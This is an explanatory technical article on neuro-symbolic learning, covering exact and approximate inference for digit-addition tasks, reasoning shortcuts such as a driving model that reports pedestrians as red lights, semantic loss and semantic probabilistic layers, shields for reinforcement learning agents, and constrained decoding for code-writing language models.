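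*EM-NeSy* (Seibt, De Raedt and Marra, 2026) used belief propagation, which is exact for chains like this one, to train on sums of two 100-digit numbers. The trained system got only 9% to 12% of the sums right. That is close to the best one can expect, since a network that reads 99% of digits correctly reads all 200 correctly only 13% of the time. Sudoku has no such chain, because each cell in a 9-by-9 grid must differ from 20 others.

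### Faster circuits, learned estimates and samples

Maene and colleagues made the circuits run faster while keeping the counting exact, so the answers are just as accurate. Standard software processes the nodes one at a time. Their method, KLay, merges duplicate nodes and sorts the nodes into layers so that a graphics processor can compute a whole layer at once. With KLay inside DeepProbLog, one pass through the training data for two-digit sums took 1.25 seconds instead of 323. In a route-finding task whose circuit had 1.1 million nodes, the time to evaluate the circuit and its gradients for 128 examples fell from 11.5 seconds to 1.6 milliseconds. However, the software must still compile the circuit first, and the circuit must fit in memory, so KLay doesn't help when compilation fails.

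A-NeSI, by van Krieken and colleagues, replaces the circuit with a second network trained to estimate the result of the count. Their software can generate unlimited training data for this network without any images. It generates random digit probabilities, draws digits from them, and runs the addition program on those digits. The second network learns to predict the resulting sum, one digit at a time, from the probabilities. The digit reader then trains by backpropagation through the second network.

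On 15-digit numbers, A-NeSI got up to 76.8% of sums right when it ran the addition program on the digits identified by its digit-reading network. That is slightly more than the 74% expected from a network that reads each digit with 99% accuracy. When the second network predicted the sums instead, accuracy was 61.8%, so its estimates were good enough to train the digit-reading network but too inaccurate to replace the program.

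A-NeSI gives up any bound on the error in its gradients. On route-finding maps of 30 by 30 squares, it found a shortest path only 17% of the time, and van Krieken and colleagues suspect that the second network was too inaccurate on maps of this size.

Sampling is another way to avoid the full count. *EXPLAIN, AGREE, LEARN* (Verreet, De Smet and colleagues, 2024) introduces EXAL, which searches at random for explanations of the label. For the sum of 3 above, it might find only "A is 1 and B is 2". EXAL weights each explanation it finds by the probability the network gives it, then trains the network on the weighted explanations as if they were digit labels. The probabilities of the sampled explanations add up to a lower bound on the label's probability, in this case 0.35 when the true value is 0.41. Sampling combinations that don't give the label provides an upper bound, and both bounds become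 exact once the samples cover every possibility. With long numbers, however, any sample of practical size leaves out nearly all the explanations.

Seibt and colleagues compared these methods on 15-digit sums. EXAL reached 62.6% accuracy after 42 minutes of training. A-NeSI reached 55.9% after 58 minutes, well below the figure van Krieken and colleagues report. The fastest version of exact belief propagation reached about 75% in two minutes. Where a problem has structure that an exact method can use, approximation may be both slower and less accurate.

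### Searching with certified bounds

Valentin, Genevès and colleagues (2026), in *DPNL*, replace compilation with a search that skips as many digit combinations as possible. The search fixes one digit at a time. After each step, a procedure called an oracle examines the digits fixed so far and returns one of three results: every way of filling in the rest produces the label, no way does, or the case is undecided. The search continues only in undecided cases. The oracle can be the addition program itself, run until it needs a digit that has no value yet, or a solver that can decide more cases early. *On Scaling Neurosymbolic Programming through Guided Logical Inference* (2025) describes how to build an oracle for DeepProbLog programs.

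The search can also stop early and return an interval that is certain to contain the true probability. In the example with a sum of 3, the interval starts as 0 to 1. If A is 0, the sum can't be 3, so a good oracle rules out that branch and the upper bound drops by 0.1 to 0.9. If A is 1, the sum depends on B. B = 2 gives a sum of 3, which raises the lower bound to 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, and the other two values of B don't, which lowers the upper bound by another 0.35 to 0.55. If the search stops before trying A = 2, it returns the interval from 0.35 to 0.55. The midpoint, 0.45, is close to the exact value of 0.41.

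Valentin and colleagues trained several systems on the addition task for similar, fairly short periods. The table shows the percentage of correct sums and the reasoning time per training example.

| Method | 2-digit numbers | 3-digit | 4-digit | 8-digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 91.0%, 0.48 s | Timed out | Timed out | Timed out |
| DPNL, full search | 91.0%, 0.03 s | 87.4%, 0.48 s | 83.2%, 6.1 s | Timed out |
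| DPNL, time limit | 91.2%, 0.006 s | 86.4%, 0.03 s | 82.7%, 0.27 s | 72.3%, 1.9 s |
| A-NeSI, explainable version | 89.5%, 0.02 s | 77.1%, 0.02 s | 65.8%, 0.03 s | 70.2%, 0.03 s |

Full search is 16 times as fast as DeepProbLog on two-digit numbers, but its time still grows exponentially, by a factor of 13 to 16 with each extra digit. A-NeSI's time barely changes as digits are added. Its accuracy is lower on three and four digits partly because its training was short; van Krieken and colleagues reached 92% on four digits with more training. DPNL's 72.3% on eight digits is an average over runs, with a standard deviation of 26 points.

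The interval guarantees only that the count is right to within a known error. The network may still misread the digits, and a wide interval can make training useless. In one test, the system had to decide whether a 4-by-4 grid of handwritten digits was a valid Sudoku. With 0.06 seconds of search per grid it scored 53%, barely above chance, and with 0.08 seconds it scored 88%. For 9-by-9 grids, full search timed out. The time-limited version scored 75.7% and A-NeSI scored 72.3%, both with a pretrained digit reader.

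### Why the program need not be differentiable

Seibt and colleagues write that leading neuro-symbolic models require a differentiable symbolic component. Marra and colleagues list this belief as a misconception, although Marra co-wrote both papers. The worked example reconciles the two claims. The addition rule only determined which products to sum for P(sum = 3). Such a sum varies smoothly with the network's probabilities whatever the rule is, so the example never required the derivative of addition itself. For the same reason, DPNL's oracle can be any program that returns correct answers.

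However, DeepProbLog differentiates through the counting procedure. This is easy for a circuit of sums and products. It is harder when the count comes from random samples, and it uses a lot of memory when the count comes from an iterative method, because all the intermediate results have to be stored.

EM-NeSy avoids those derivatives with expectation-maximization, a standard algorithm for learning when some variables are hidden. It first works out how probable each digit is once the label is known. In the example the two explanations contribute 0.35 and 0.06 to a total of 0.41. Given that the sum is 3, A is therefore a 1 with probability 0.35/0.41 = 0.854 and a 2 with probability 0.146. The second step trains the network on image A with these probabilities as its label, and no derivative passes through the logic. The loss is now

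−(0.854 ln a₁ + 0.146 ln a₂)

Its slope is −0.854/0.7 = −1.22 for a₁ and −0.146/0.2 = −0.73 for a₂, as before. Seibt and colleagues prove that the two gradients are equal whenever the inference is exact.

On 100-digit sums, EM-NeSy cut training time from 36 minutes to 8.5 and peak memory from 91 gigabytes to 36, compared with backpropagation through the same belief propagation. It gains little with a compiled circuit, because backpropagation through the circuit already computes these corrected probabilities quickly.

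The first step can use any inference method, but a poor approximation leads to poor training. When Seibt and colleagues used only the single most probable explanation of each label, average accuracy on four-digit sums fell from 92.5% to 33%.

Abductive learning, which dates from 2018, also turns the final label into labels for the network, but its logical reasoning is deterministic. Abduction means inferring facts that would explain an observation. Suppose the label in the example were 2. The network's most probable predictions, 1 for A and 2 for B, add up to 3, so they need revising. The pairs that add up to 2 are 0 and 2 (probability 0.05), 1 and 1 (0.21), and 2 and 0 (0.04). A method that picks the most probable revision would relabel B as 1 and train the network on that pair. EM-NeSy would give the same pair a weight of 0.7 and divide the rest between the other two. Abductive learning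 needs just one consistent revision, so it can use a logic system without probabilities. But early in training, when the network's predictions are poor, the chosen revision may well be wrong.

### Independent readings and dependent facts

The example multiplied 0.7 by 0.5, which assumes that the readings of the two images are independent. DPNL and A-NeSI both include this assumption in their definitions of the problem. Marra and colleagues describe another misconception, that this assumption limits neuro-symbolic systems in general.

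In DeepProbLog, the basic random facts are independent, but the rules can make other statements depend on each other. In the burglar alarm example, the original program also includes John, who hears the alarm with probability 0.4 and then calls. The alarm sounds with probability 0.28, so Mary calls with probability 0.14 and John with probability 0.112. If the calls were independent, both would happen with probability 0.016. The program gives 0.28 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.056, more than three times as much, because the two calls have a common cause. A programmer could link digit readings in the same way, for example through a fact about the handwriting in both images, though this would make the count larger. Other systems, such as those based on Markov logic, model the joint probabilities directly.

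The assumption does matter in the common design where a network classifies each image independently. Suppose the sum is 3 and the images are too unclear to show which is the 1 and which is the 2. The correct distribution gives probability 0.5 to "1 and 2" and 0.5 to "2 and 1". Two independent predictions can't express this. If each image is a 1 or a 2 with equal probability, half of the total probability goes to 1 + 1 and 2 + 2, so P(sum = 3) is only 0.5. The network can raise P(sum = 3) to 1 by giving either order probability 1, so training pushes it towards certainty that the images don't justify.

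## A driving model that obeys the rules with the wrong concepts

DeepProbLog could learn digits from sums because some sums fit only one pair of digits. The label "stop" on a dashcam image is much less informative, since the reason could be a red light or a person on the road. A network trained on such labels can learn the wrong concepts (the named facts it passes to the program) and still get every answer right. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut.

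### Pedestrians reported as red lights

The standard example comes from *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (Marconato, Vergari and colleagues, 2023). A network predicts whether each image contains a red light and whether it contains a pedestrian. A rule then outputs "stop" if the network detects either one and "go" otherwise. The training labels give only the correct decision.

Suppose the network learns to report "red light" when it sees a red light or a person, and never reports a pedestrian. The table shows the resulting decisions, first in an ordinary car and then in an ambulance on an emergency call. The ambulance may pass red lights but must still stop for people.

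| On the road | Network's report | Ordinary car | Ambulance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Nothing | Go | Go |
| Red light | Red light | Stop | Go |
| Pedestrian | Red light | Stop | Go (wrong) |
| Both | Red light | Stop | Go (wrong) |

The ordinary car makes the right decision every time, so more training images of the same kind can't expose the error. The ambulance drives at the pedestrian even though its rule is correct and the program applies it exactly.

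The car's trace, "red light, therefore stop", accurately records the computation, and rerunning it gives the same decision. But when the image shows a person crossing at a green light, the trace misdescribes the scene, and only someone who compares it with the image will notice. Formal verification has the same weakness, which matters for any safety case that relies on it. A proof that the car stops whenever the pedestrian concept is true would hold for this network, because the network never outputs that concept as true.

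The wrong concepts do no harm in a car that only ever uses the original rule and whose explanations nobody reads. Marconato, Morettin and colleagues stress in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (2026) that shortcuts don't reduce accuracy on familiar data or compliance with the rules. The harm comes when someone reuses the concepts with a different rule or trusts an explanation based on them.

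### Defining and counting shortcuts

Write g for the list of true concepts in an image and β for the rule, which turns a list of concepts into a label. If every image shows its concepts clearly, a map α from true concepts to reported ones describes what the network has learned. A correct network has the identity map, α(g) = g. A reasoning shortcut is any other map for which

β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data

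In words, the rule returns the same label for the reported concepts as for the true ones. To count the shortcuts, one goes through all the maps the network could learn, counts those that meet the condition, and subtracts 1 for the correct map:

number of shortcuts = Σ 1[β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data] − 1, taken over all maps α

The bracket is worth 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise.

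Shortcuts are easy to count when the training data cover every combination of concepts and the network can learn any map. If M combinations lead to the same label, the network can report any of the M for each of them, which gives M^M possibilities. In the driving example, one combination means go and three mean stop, so there are 1¹ × 3³ = 27 maps. Of these, 26 are shortcuts, and 15 of the shortcuts would send the ambulance towards a pedestrian in at least one situation. With a third concept for a green light, and only one combination in eight meaning go, the number of shortcuts rises to 7⁷ − 1 = 823,542.

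A network can also split its probability between several shortcuts. In systems like DeepProbLog, these mixtures contain only maps that the formula already counts, so a count of zero rules them out too. The count doesn't depend on the reasoning method, because all designs that apply the same rule to the same definite concepts get the same label.

Listing the maps by hand soon becomes impossible. *A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (Bortolotti, Marconato and colleagues, 2024) introduces a set of test tasks called rsbench and a tool, countrss, that writes the condition as a logical formula and uses a solver to count the solutions. The tool considers only maps that reorder the concepts and then copy each one, flip it, or fix it at yes or no. Three yes-or-no concepts allow 6 × 4³ = 384 such maps. For the XOR of three bits, one training example leaves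 192 of them, and complete data still leave 24, including the correct one.

### Flipped bits and a row of zeros

For the XOR of two bits, two combinations lead to each label, so 2² × 2² = 16 maps from true pairs to predicted pairs preserve the label, and 15 of them are shortcuts. If the same network reads each bit separately, the only remaining shortcut is to read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0. This turns 01 into 10 and 00 into 11 without changing the XOR of either pair, so no number of XOR labels can rule it out. With three bits, however, flipping all of them changes the XOR, so a network that reads each bit in the same way has no shortcut.

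Marconato and colleagues trained three kinds of neuro-symbolic system on the digit task, using data that included every pair of digits. When the network could process both images together, between 83% and 100% of the well-trained systems learned a shortcut, the simplest of which is to report the two digits in the wrong order. None of them learned a shortcut when the network processed the images separately.

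In Marra and colleagues' example, the only training signal is that the first digit plus the second equals the third. If one network reads all the images and the data cover every such sum, the only shortcut is to read every image as 0. If α(a) is the digit the network reports for an image of a, the rule requires α(a) + α(b) = α(a + b). Setting a and b to 0 gives α(0) = 0, and adding 1 repeatedly gives α(2) = 2α(1), α(3) = 3α(1), and so on up to α(9) = 9α(1). No digit exceeds 9, so α(1) must be 1, which is the correct reading, or 0, which turns every digit into 0. One labelled image of a 7 would in principle rule out the all-zero reading. If the training images contained no digit above 4, doubling every digit would also satisfy the rule.

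### A disputed measure of symmetry

Takemura, Inoue and Nishino, in *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026), trace shortcuts to symmetries in the rules. They define a symmetry as a relabelling of values that turns every solution of the rules into another solution, as swapping 0 and 1 does for two-bit XOR. Two shortcuts that differ only by such a relabelling are versions of the same mistake. Symmetry doesn't explain pairs of solutions that no relabelling connects.

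Xu (2026), in *Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries*, objects that this definition applies one relabelling to all concepts, as though they shared a single set of values. They don't in rsbench, whose CLE4EVR task, which uses rendered three-dimensional objects, has two colours, three shapes, two materials and three sizes by default. Padding the shorter lists with dummy values makes the definition fit, but 90.91% of the solution pairs are then classed as unexplained, compared with 0% when each concept has its own relabelling. The padded result also depends on the order in which a configuration file lists the attributes. The original definition doesn't prescribe padding, and Xu describes another translation that avoids the error, so the fair criticism is that the definition is incomplete and that padding, the most direct way to complete it, gives misleading results.

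Even the corrected measure helps little with the pedestrian example, because the symmetry there is between two concepts. Swapping "yes" and "no" within one or both concepts always turns one of the three stop combinations into the go combination.

Xu's training experiments show more about what networks do. On arithmetic with handwritten digits, trained models gave the right label with wrong digits in 94 cases, all of them where a product was 0. Zero times any digit is 0, so that label doesn't determine the other digit. When Xu changed the rule so that 7 played the role of 0, all the errors involved 7 instead. Twelve other labels that are ambiguous according to the theory produced no such errors. A shortcut count therefore shows which mistakes are consistent with the labels, but trained models may make only a few of them.

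### Label scores beside concept scores

The main test on real images is BDD-OIA, a set of dashcam images, 16,082 for training and 4,572 for testing. It has the same four actions and 21 concepts as VLC's traffic test. Marconato and colleagues scored both actions and concepts with F1, which penalises false alarms and misses and has a maximum of 100. DeepProbLog, trained only on the actions, scored 71.4 for actions and 39.4 for concepts. Shortcuts probably don't fully explain the low concept score, because a network trained directly on concept labels reached only 60.3.

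Part of the remaining problem is the labels. In many images where a left turn is allowed, the annotations mark the concepts needed to justify the turn as absent. A network trained on these annotations learns to report those concepts as absent too, so more concept training doesn't help with these images. Xu also points out that one of the 21 concepts is redundant. "Road clear" is true exactly when there is no car, person, rider or other obstacle, which leaves 20 independent concepts. An analysis that treats all 21 as independent gets the wrong set of possible combinations, although the redundancy isn't an annotation error.

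Researchers can't rearrange real dashcam images to test a new rule, so rsbench includes SDD-OIA, a synthetic version with rendered traffic scenes. Bortolotti and colleagues used it to run the emergency test. They compared DeepProbLog, Logic Tensor Networks, which use fuzzy logic, and three designs without built-in rules. One was a concept bottleneck model, a network that predicts named concepts and then computes the answer from them with a simple learned layer. It received labels for some of the concepts. The other two were a plain network and a network built on CLIP, a pretrained image model.

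Each cell in the first three columns gives the label score, then the concept score, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last column gives the label score under the emergency rule.

| System | Even and odd sums | Shapes and colours | Synthetic traffic | Emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepProbLog | 94 / 6 | 87 / 25 | 80 / 49 | 62 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 66 / 5 | 77 / 35 | 82 / 46 | 72 |
| Concept bottleneck | 89 / 44 | 36 / 59 | 60 / 61 | 45 |
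| Plain network | 57 / 7 | 72 / 33 | 93 / 44 | 47 |
| Network with CLIP | 62 / 4 | 99 / 32 | 90 / 43 | 81 |

DeepProbLog's scores on the first task, 94 and 6, are the furthest apart. The training data for that task contain only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, eight with two even digits and eight with two odd ones. For instance, if 0 and 6 appear only with each other, a model can read both as 3 and still get their sum right.

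Every system scored lower under the emergency rule, as one would expect if the concepts were wrong. But the network with CLIP dropped the least, even though it had the lowest concept score on synthetic traffic. That concept score is hard to interpret because neither this network nor the plain one outputs concepts. Bortolotti and colleagues had to infer them from the networks' internal activity, which adds noise.

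Concept bottleneck models can also learn the wrong rule, because they learn the rule as well as the concepts. Suppose a model must predict whether the sum of two digits is odd, and its training data contain no pairs with an even digit followed by an odd one. If the model represents odd digits as 1 and even digits as 0, subtracting the second value from the first gives the right answer on every training pair, but gives −1 instead of 1 on the missing pairs. Concept labels alone therefore can't guarantee a correct trace, since the rule can be wrong even when the concepts are correct.

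### Concept labels and second tasks

Labelling the concepts is the most direct remedy. On BDD-OIA, it raised DeepProbLog's concept score from 39.4 to 60.5 but lowered its action score from 71.4 to 68.2. But someone has to annotate the images, and in the worst case the annotations must cover every combination of concepts, which is about a million for twenty yes-or-no concepts. A pretrained model can supply labels more cheaply, but these models sometimes get even basic concepts wrong.

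Partial labels may not help by themselves. On the task with even and odd sums, DeepProbLog's concept score was still 0.1 with labels for the digits 4 and 9. Marconato and colleagues then added a loss term that rewards the network for using all ten digits about equally often, and the score rose to 88.0. It reached 96.2 when a second network also had to redraw each image from the predicted digits. Neither addition worked without the labels.

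A second task with the same concepts can replace some of this annotation. If an image shows 4 and 5 and the label is their sum, 9, the network could read them as 3 and 6. If it must also predict the product, 20, only 4 and 5 fit both labels. In an experiment with three pairs of digits, DeepProbLog's concept score was 0.0 when it learned sums, 37.6 when it learned products and 99.8 when it learned both. The two labels don't always suffice, because exchanging 4 and 5 changes neither the sum nor the product. Marconato and colleagues state in their 2026 overview that the sums and products of two pairs, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2, fix all four digits, but at least one more example is necessary to tell 4 from 5.

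The emergency rule could serve as the driving model's second task. Training on ordinary and emergency decisions together would reduce the 26 shortcuts to 3, and those would get only the traffic light wrong, and only when a pedestrian is present. This would require collecting emergency examples with correct decisions before anyone relies on the concepts. A useful second task is also harder to find when nobody knows which concepts the network has confused.

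### Prototypes from a few labelled images

Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use a small number of labelled examples to guide how a network assigns concepts to all other images. The network turns each image into a list of numbers, which serve as the coordinates of a point in space. The average position of a concept's labelled examples is its prototype. The network assigns concepts to a new image based on the image's distance from each prototype, so during training it has to satisfy the rule while keeping similar images together.

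On the even and odd sums, using one labelled image per digit as a prototype raised DeepProbLog's concept accuracy from 8% to 97%. Pretraining an ordinary reader on the same images, plus more than 150 altered copies, gave 64%. The gap was much smaller on the shapes and colours, where prototypes reached 94% and pretraining 92%. Prototypes also need labelled examples of nearly every concept. When Andolfi and Giunchiglia left one of the shape and colour concepts unlabelled, DeepProbLog's concept score fell from 94 to 65.

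Real traffic was much harder. With 126 annotated images from BDD-OIA, the concept score rose from 8 to 16 (standard deviation 15). The baseline of 8 is far below the 39.4 in the earlier experiments, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Concept collapse, which measures how far a network merges different concepts into one, improved more clearly, falling from 0.82 to 0.35. The method assumes that images of the same concept form a cluster, which is plausible for a handwritten 7 but less so for a whole street scene in which several concepts are true at once. According to the 2026 overview, none of the remedies tried on BDD-OIA prevents all shortcuts.

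### Reporting doubt about ambiguous concepts

When concept labels are too expensive, a system can at least indicate which concepts it may have confused. BEARS, a method from 2024, trains several networks on the same task and rewards them for learning different concepts that fit the task labels. One network may classify people as red lights while another classifies red lights as people, so averaging their outputs makes both concepts uncertain. All the networks classify green lights the same way, so confidence in that concept stays high. Five to ten networks are usually enough, but training them takes more compute than training one.

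A single network that predicts each concept independently can't express this doubt, for the same reason as with two unclear digits that add up to 3. Giving "red light" and "pedestrian" a probability of 0.5 each would leave a 25% chance that the rule returns "go". BEARS avoids this because each of its networks can be certain by itself. NeSyDM, a newer method, uses one network that fills in the concepts step by step, so later predictions can depend on earlier ones. Marconato and colleagues report in their overview that NeSyDM matches or improves on BEARS, both in how well its confidence reflects its accuracy and in concept accuracy on unfamiliar data.

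Neither method removes the shortcut, and an ambulance would still need a rule for what to do when the system is unsure whether it sees a pedestrian. The uncertainty also shows where labels would help most. An annotator can skip the green lights and label only the images in which the system can't tell a person from a red light.

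## Rules as a training penalty and rules enforced in use

DeepProbLog applies its rule during training and again each time someone uses the system. A simpler design uses the rule only in training, where breaking it adds a penalty to the loss. Other designs keep applying the rule after training and block any output that breaks it. Marra and colleagues describe the penalty as encouraging compliance and the blocking as enforcing it. Training with a penalty can produce a network that sometimes breaks the rule, if that reduces errors elsewhere, and nothing checks whether its outputs on new inputs follow the rule.

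### The semantic loss

Suppose a network sorts photographs into cats, dogs and horses. It has three outputs, one probability per animal, and the rule is that exactly one of them is true. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge*, introduced a penalty for such rules. It treats each output as an independent coin toss with the given probability, and takes the negative logarithm of the chance that the tosses satisfy the rule:

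L(α, p) = −ln Σ [ Π pᵢ over the true outputs × Π (1 − pᵢ) over the false ones ], taken over all assignments that satisfy α

Here α is the rule and pᵢ is the network's probability for output i. If the outputs are 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, three assignments satisfy the rule:

only the first is true: 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.504
only the second is true: 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.054
only the third is true: 0.2 × 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.014

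These probabilities add up to 0.572, so the loss is −ln 0.572 = 0.56. If training moves the outputs to 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the probability rises to 0.961 and the loss falls to 0.04. The sum is a weighted model count. For harder rules, Xu and colleagues compile the formula into a circuit, as DeepProbLog does.

The remaining 3.9% is the chance that the tosses make no output true, or more than one. In practice, most systems instead accept every output above 0.5, and by that standard both sets of outputs obey the rule. On an unfamiliar photograph, however, the same network might produce 0.6, 0.6 and 0.1, and report both a cat and a dog. The penalty applies only during training, so a low loss on the training images can't prevent this.

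The semantic loss can be computed without knowing which animal is correct, so it can also use unlabelled images. Xu and colleagues trained a network on MNIST with labels for only 100 digits. The semantic loss raised its accuracy from 78.5% to 98.4%. But with a penalty that rewards confident predictions and contains no logic, the network reached 96.3%, so the rule probably accounts for little of the gain. When every image had a label, the semantic loss made no difference.

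Logic Tensor Networks apply the same idea with fuzzy logic. They replace "and", "or" and "not" with arithmetic on degrees of truth, and training raises the rules' degree of truth. This avoids the slow count, but the result can depend on how a rule is written. If "and" means multiplication and A has degree 0.5, then "A and A" has degree 0.25, although the two statements mean the same thing in ordinary logic. The semantic loss gives −ln 0.5 for both. When Xu and colleagues wrote the exactly-one rule in a similar fuzzy logic in two ways, neither version was useful for training, because one had the same value whatever the network predicted and the other varied by less than 0.01.

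### Giving invalid outputs probability zero

A penalty matters more when a network has many outputs that must fit together. In one of Xu and colleagues' tests, the network receives a 4-by-4 grid with some connections missing and must mark those that form the shortest path between two points. A network trained without the penalty marked 86% of individual connections correctly, but only 7% of its answers formed a path, and the rest had gaps or loose ends.

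Ahmed, Teso and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic Probabilistic Layers for Neuro-Symbolic Learning*, replaced the network's last layer with one that can't produce such outputs. The layer computes

p(y | x) = q(y | x) · c(x, y) / Z(x)

where x is the input, y is a complete output, and q is a probability distribution that the network supplies. The factor c is 1 if y satisfies the rule and 0 otherwise. Z is the total of q · c over all outputs, so dividing by it makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1.

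In the animal example, if q treats the three outputs as independent, Z is 0.572, as before. The layer divides the probability of each of the three valid cases by Z, which gives "cat only" a probability of 0.881, "dog only" 0.094 and "horse only" 0.024. "Cat and dog" gets exactly zero for every photograph. The semantic loss in this case is −ln Z, so the penalty and the layer both use Z, but only the layer still uses it after training.

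Ahmed and colleagues compared the two on three tasks. The first used the small grid. The second was to predict how a person would rank four kinds of sushi from their ranking of six others. The third was to find the easiest route across a 12-by-12 terrain map from the computer game Warcraft II, given only a picture of the map. Each table cell shows the percentage of outputs that were entirely correct, then the percentage that were valid.

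| Method | Small grid | Sushi rankings | Warcraft maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 5.6 / 7.0 | 1.0 / 2.7 | 55.0 / 56.9 |
| With semantic loss | 28.5 / 75.2 | 15.0 / 69.8 | 59.4 / 61.2 |
| With semantic probabilistic layer | 37.6 / 100 | 20.8 / 100 | 78.2 / 100 |

In Xu and colleagues' own runs, the semantic loss had produced fewer valid outputs, 69.9% on the grid and 55.3% on the rankings. A later version of the penalty, which also rewards confidence in valid outputs, reached 91.6% on the grid and 96.0% on the rankings. So a penalty can come close to full compliance on these tasks, though it helped much less on the Warcraft maps.

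The layer's 100% doesn't measure whether its outputs are correct. On the small grid, 62% of its answers were valid paths but not the shortest. On the Warcraft maps, it found far more correct routes than the plain network but classified slightly fewer individual squares correctly (96.3% against 97.7%). When the layer is wrong, it gives a different complete route, usually with nearly the same total weight, while the plain network may give the right route with a square missing.

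Guaranteed validity explains only part of the gain in accuracy. Ahmed and colleagues compared their layer with an earlier method that also guarantees valid outputs, using 12 tasks with hierarchies of labels, where "cat" implies "animal". Their layer got more outputs entirely right on 11 of the 12 tasks. Unlike independent outputs, its distribution q can represent labels that tend to occur together.

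The guarantee requires a rule that can be written as a logical formula and compiled into a circuit of manageable size. The circuits for q and c must also split up the variables in compatible ways, and the time to compute Z then grows with the product of the two circuits' sizes. The layer guarantees a relation between its outputs, such as that the chosen squares join up into a route, but it can't guarantee that the network identified water correctly.

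### A shield for a water tank

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A negative reward for unsafe actions is the counterpart of a training penalty, but the agent has to take those actions before it can learn from them. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) placed another program, the shield, between the agent and its environment. The shield blocks unsafe actions from the first step of training and stays in place after training.

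One of their examples is a 100-litre hot-water tank. The agent opens and closes the inlet valve and tries to keep the heater's energy use low, without knowing in advance how energy use depends on the water level. Water flows in at 1 to 2 litres per second while the valve is open, and flows out at 0 to 1 litre per second at all times. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and to limit wear, the valve must keep each new setting for at least three seconds.

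Before training, software builds the shield from two automata, which are machines with a fixed set of states that move from one state to another as they read events. The first represents the safety rule. It tracks how long ago the valve last changed, and it enters an error state if the valve changes again too soon or the water level reaches a limit. The second is an abstraction, a simplified model of the environment that describes how the water level can change under each valve setting and leaves out everything else, including energy use.

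The software combines the two into a game. One player sets the valve, and the other chooses the flows within the stated limits and tries to cause an error. The software works backwards from the error states, marking every position from which the second player can force an error, until it finds no more. The first player can avoid errors forever from any unmarked position. The shield therefore allows an action only if it leads to an unmarked position whatever the flows are. The tank game has 602 positions, and the software built the shield in less than a second.

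The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, in which 6 litres could flow in and none flow out. From 93 litres the level can reach 99, but from 94 it could reach 100. The shield also stops the agent from closing the valve below 4 litres, because the tank could lose 3 litres before the valve may open again. A monitor that checked only the current level would detect the danger at 99 litres, when the wear rule might still forbid closing the valve.

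A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can replace the agent's choice if that choice is unsafe. Replacement also works with an agent that is already trained and has no information about the shield. But such an agent may never learn to avoid unsafe actions, so the shield should stay in place.

### What shields cost and what they assume

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields on the tank, two grid worlds, a simulated car and the Atari game Seaquest. The car had to drive around a block without hitting the walls. The unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training, while the shielded car never crashed and learned faster. In Seaquest, where a submarine has to surface before its oxygen runs out, the shield prevented every violation and left the score unchanged.

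In one grid world, a robot had to visit coloured regions in order without hitting a wall or staying on a bomb for more than two steps. The shielded robot reached the highest reward, but an unshielded robot that received large penalties for unsafe moves never did. In the other grid world, which had a moving opponent, only one version of the shield led to the best route. With that version, the robot ranked its three preferred moves, the shield chose the first safe one, and the robot received no penalty for the moves the shield rejected. Other shielded robots were equally safe but settled on worse routes.

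These are small problems, and the guarantee depends on the abstraction. If water could flow into the tank at 3 litres per second, a valve opened at 93 litres could bring the level to 102. In the game, any behaviour outside the abstraction counts as a win for the player who sets the valve, so the guarantee doesn't cover that case. The shield also needs correct readings. The Seaquest agent learned from images of the screen, but its shield received the depth, the oxygen level and the number of rescued divers directly from the simulator. A shield that had to read these values from the screen could misread them, as any image classifier can.

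A shield of this kind blocks any action that could lead to an accident, however unlikely, so it would allow no action on an icy path beside a cliff, where every step carries some risk of slipping. Probabilistic shields instead use the probability of an accident. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) demonstrates them in a grid world with a slippery cliff above lava. Its software generates a probabilistic model of the grid and calculates, once, before training, the lowest achievable probability of ever ending up in the lava. A threshold then sets how much risk the shield allows. In a second grid world, an adversary chases the agent, and the software calculates the risk for an adversary that plays as well as possible.

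The guarantee now depends on the model's probabilities as well as its structure. A threshold for single actions can also let a lot of risk build up over many steps. If a shield allows a 1% chance of an accident at each step and the agent always takes the full 1%, the chance of at least one accident in 100 steps is 63%.

### Checking a program while a language model writes it

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every possible next token a probability, and ordinary software picks one. Constrained decoding adds a checker that rules out any token that would make a valid output impossible. The checker resembles a shield, with tokens as the actions.

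Checkers for grammar are common. They can ensure that every bracket closes, but not that a program does what it should. *ChopChop* (Nagy, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a framework for enforcing rules about a program's meaning. Its introductory example asks for a sum of odd numbers whose total is even. If the model has written "1+2", the checker forbids a second plus sign, because that would make 2 a complete number, and 2 is even. It allows another 2, because the model could still continue to "1+221".

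To decide this, ChopChop works out every possible continuation of the text so far. There are infinitely many, but they repeat the same patterns, so a finite graph with loops can represent them all. The user supplies functions called pruners, which remove programs that break a rule. Here one pruner removes sums that contain an even number, and another removes sums with an odd total. If any program remains, the token is allowed. ChopChop also checks the finished program, so any program it returns satisfies the rule if this final check is correct. It returns nothing if the model runs out of time first.

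Nagy and colleagues tested it on two tasks with three small code-writing models. In the first, the model had to rewrite an algebraic expression using only a fixed list of rules that define which expressions are equivalent. In the second, it had to write TypeScript, a programming language that checks whether each value has the right type, such as number or text. The table pools results from the three models and five settings for how randomly they choose tokens.

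| Constraint | Equivalent rewriting | TypeScript that compiles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17% | 72% |
| Grammar only | 26% | 60% |
| ChopChop | 83% | 86% |
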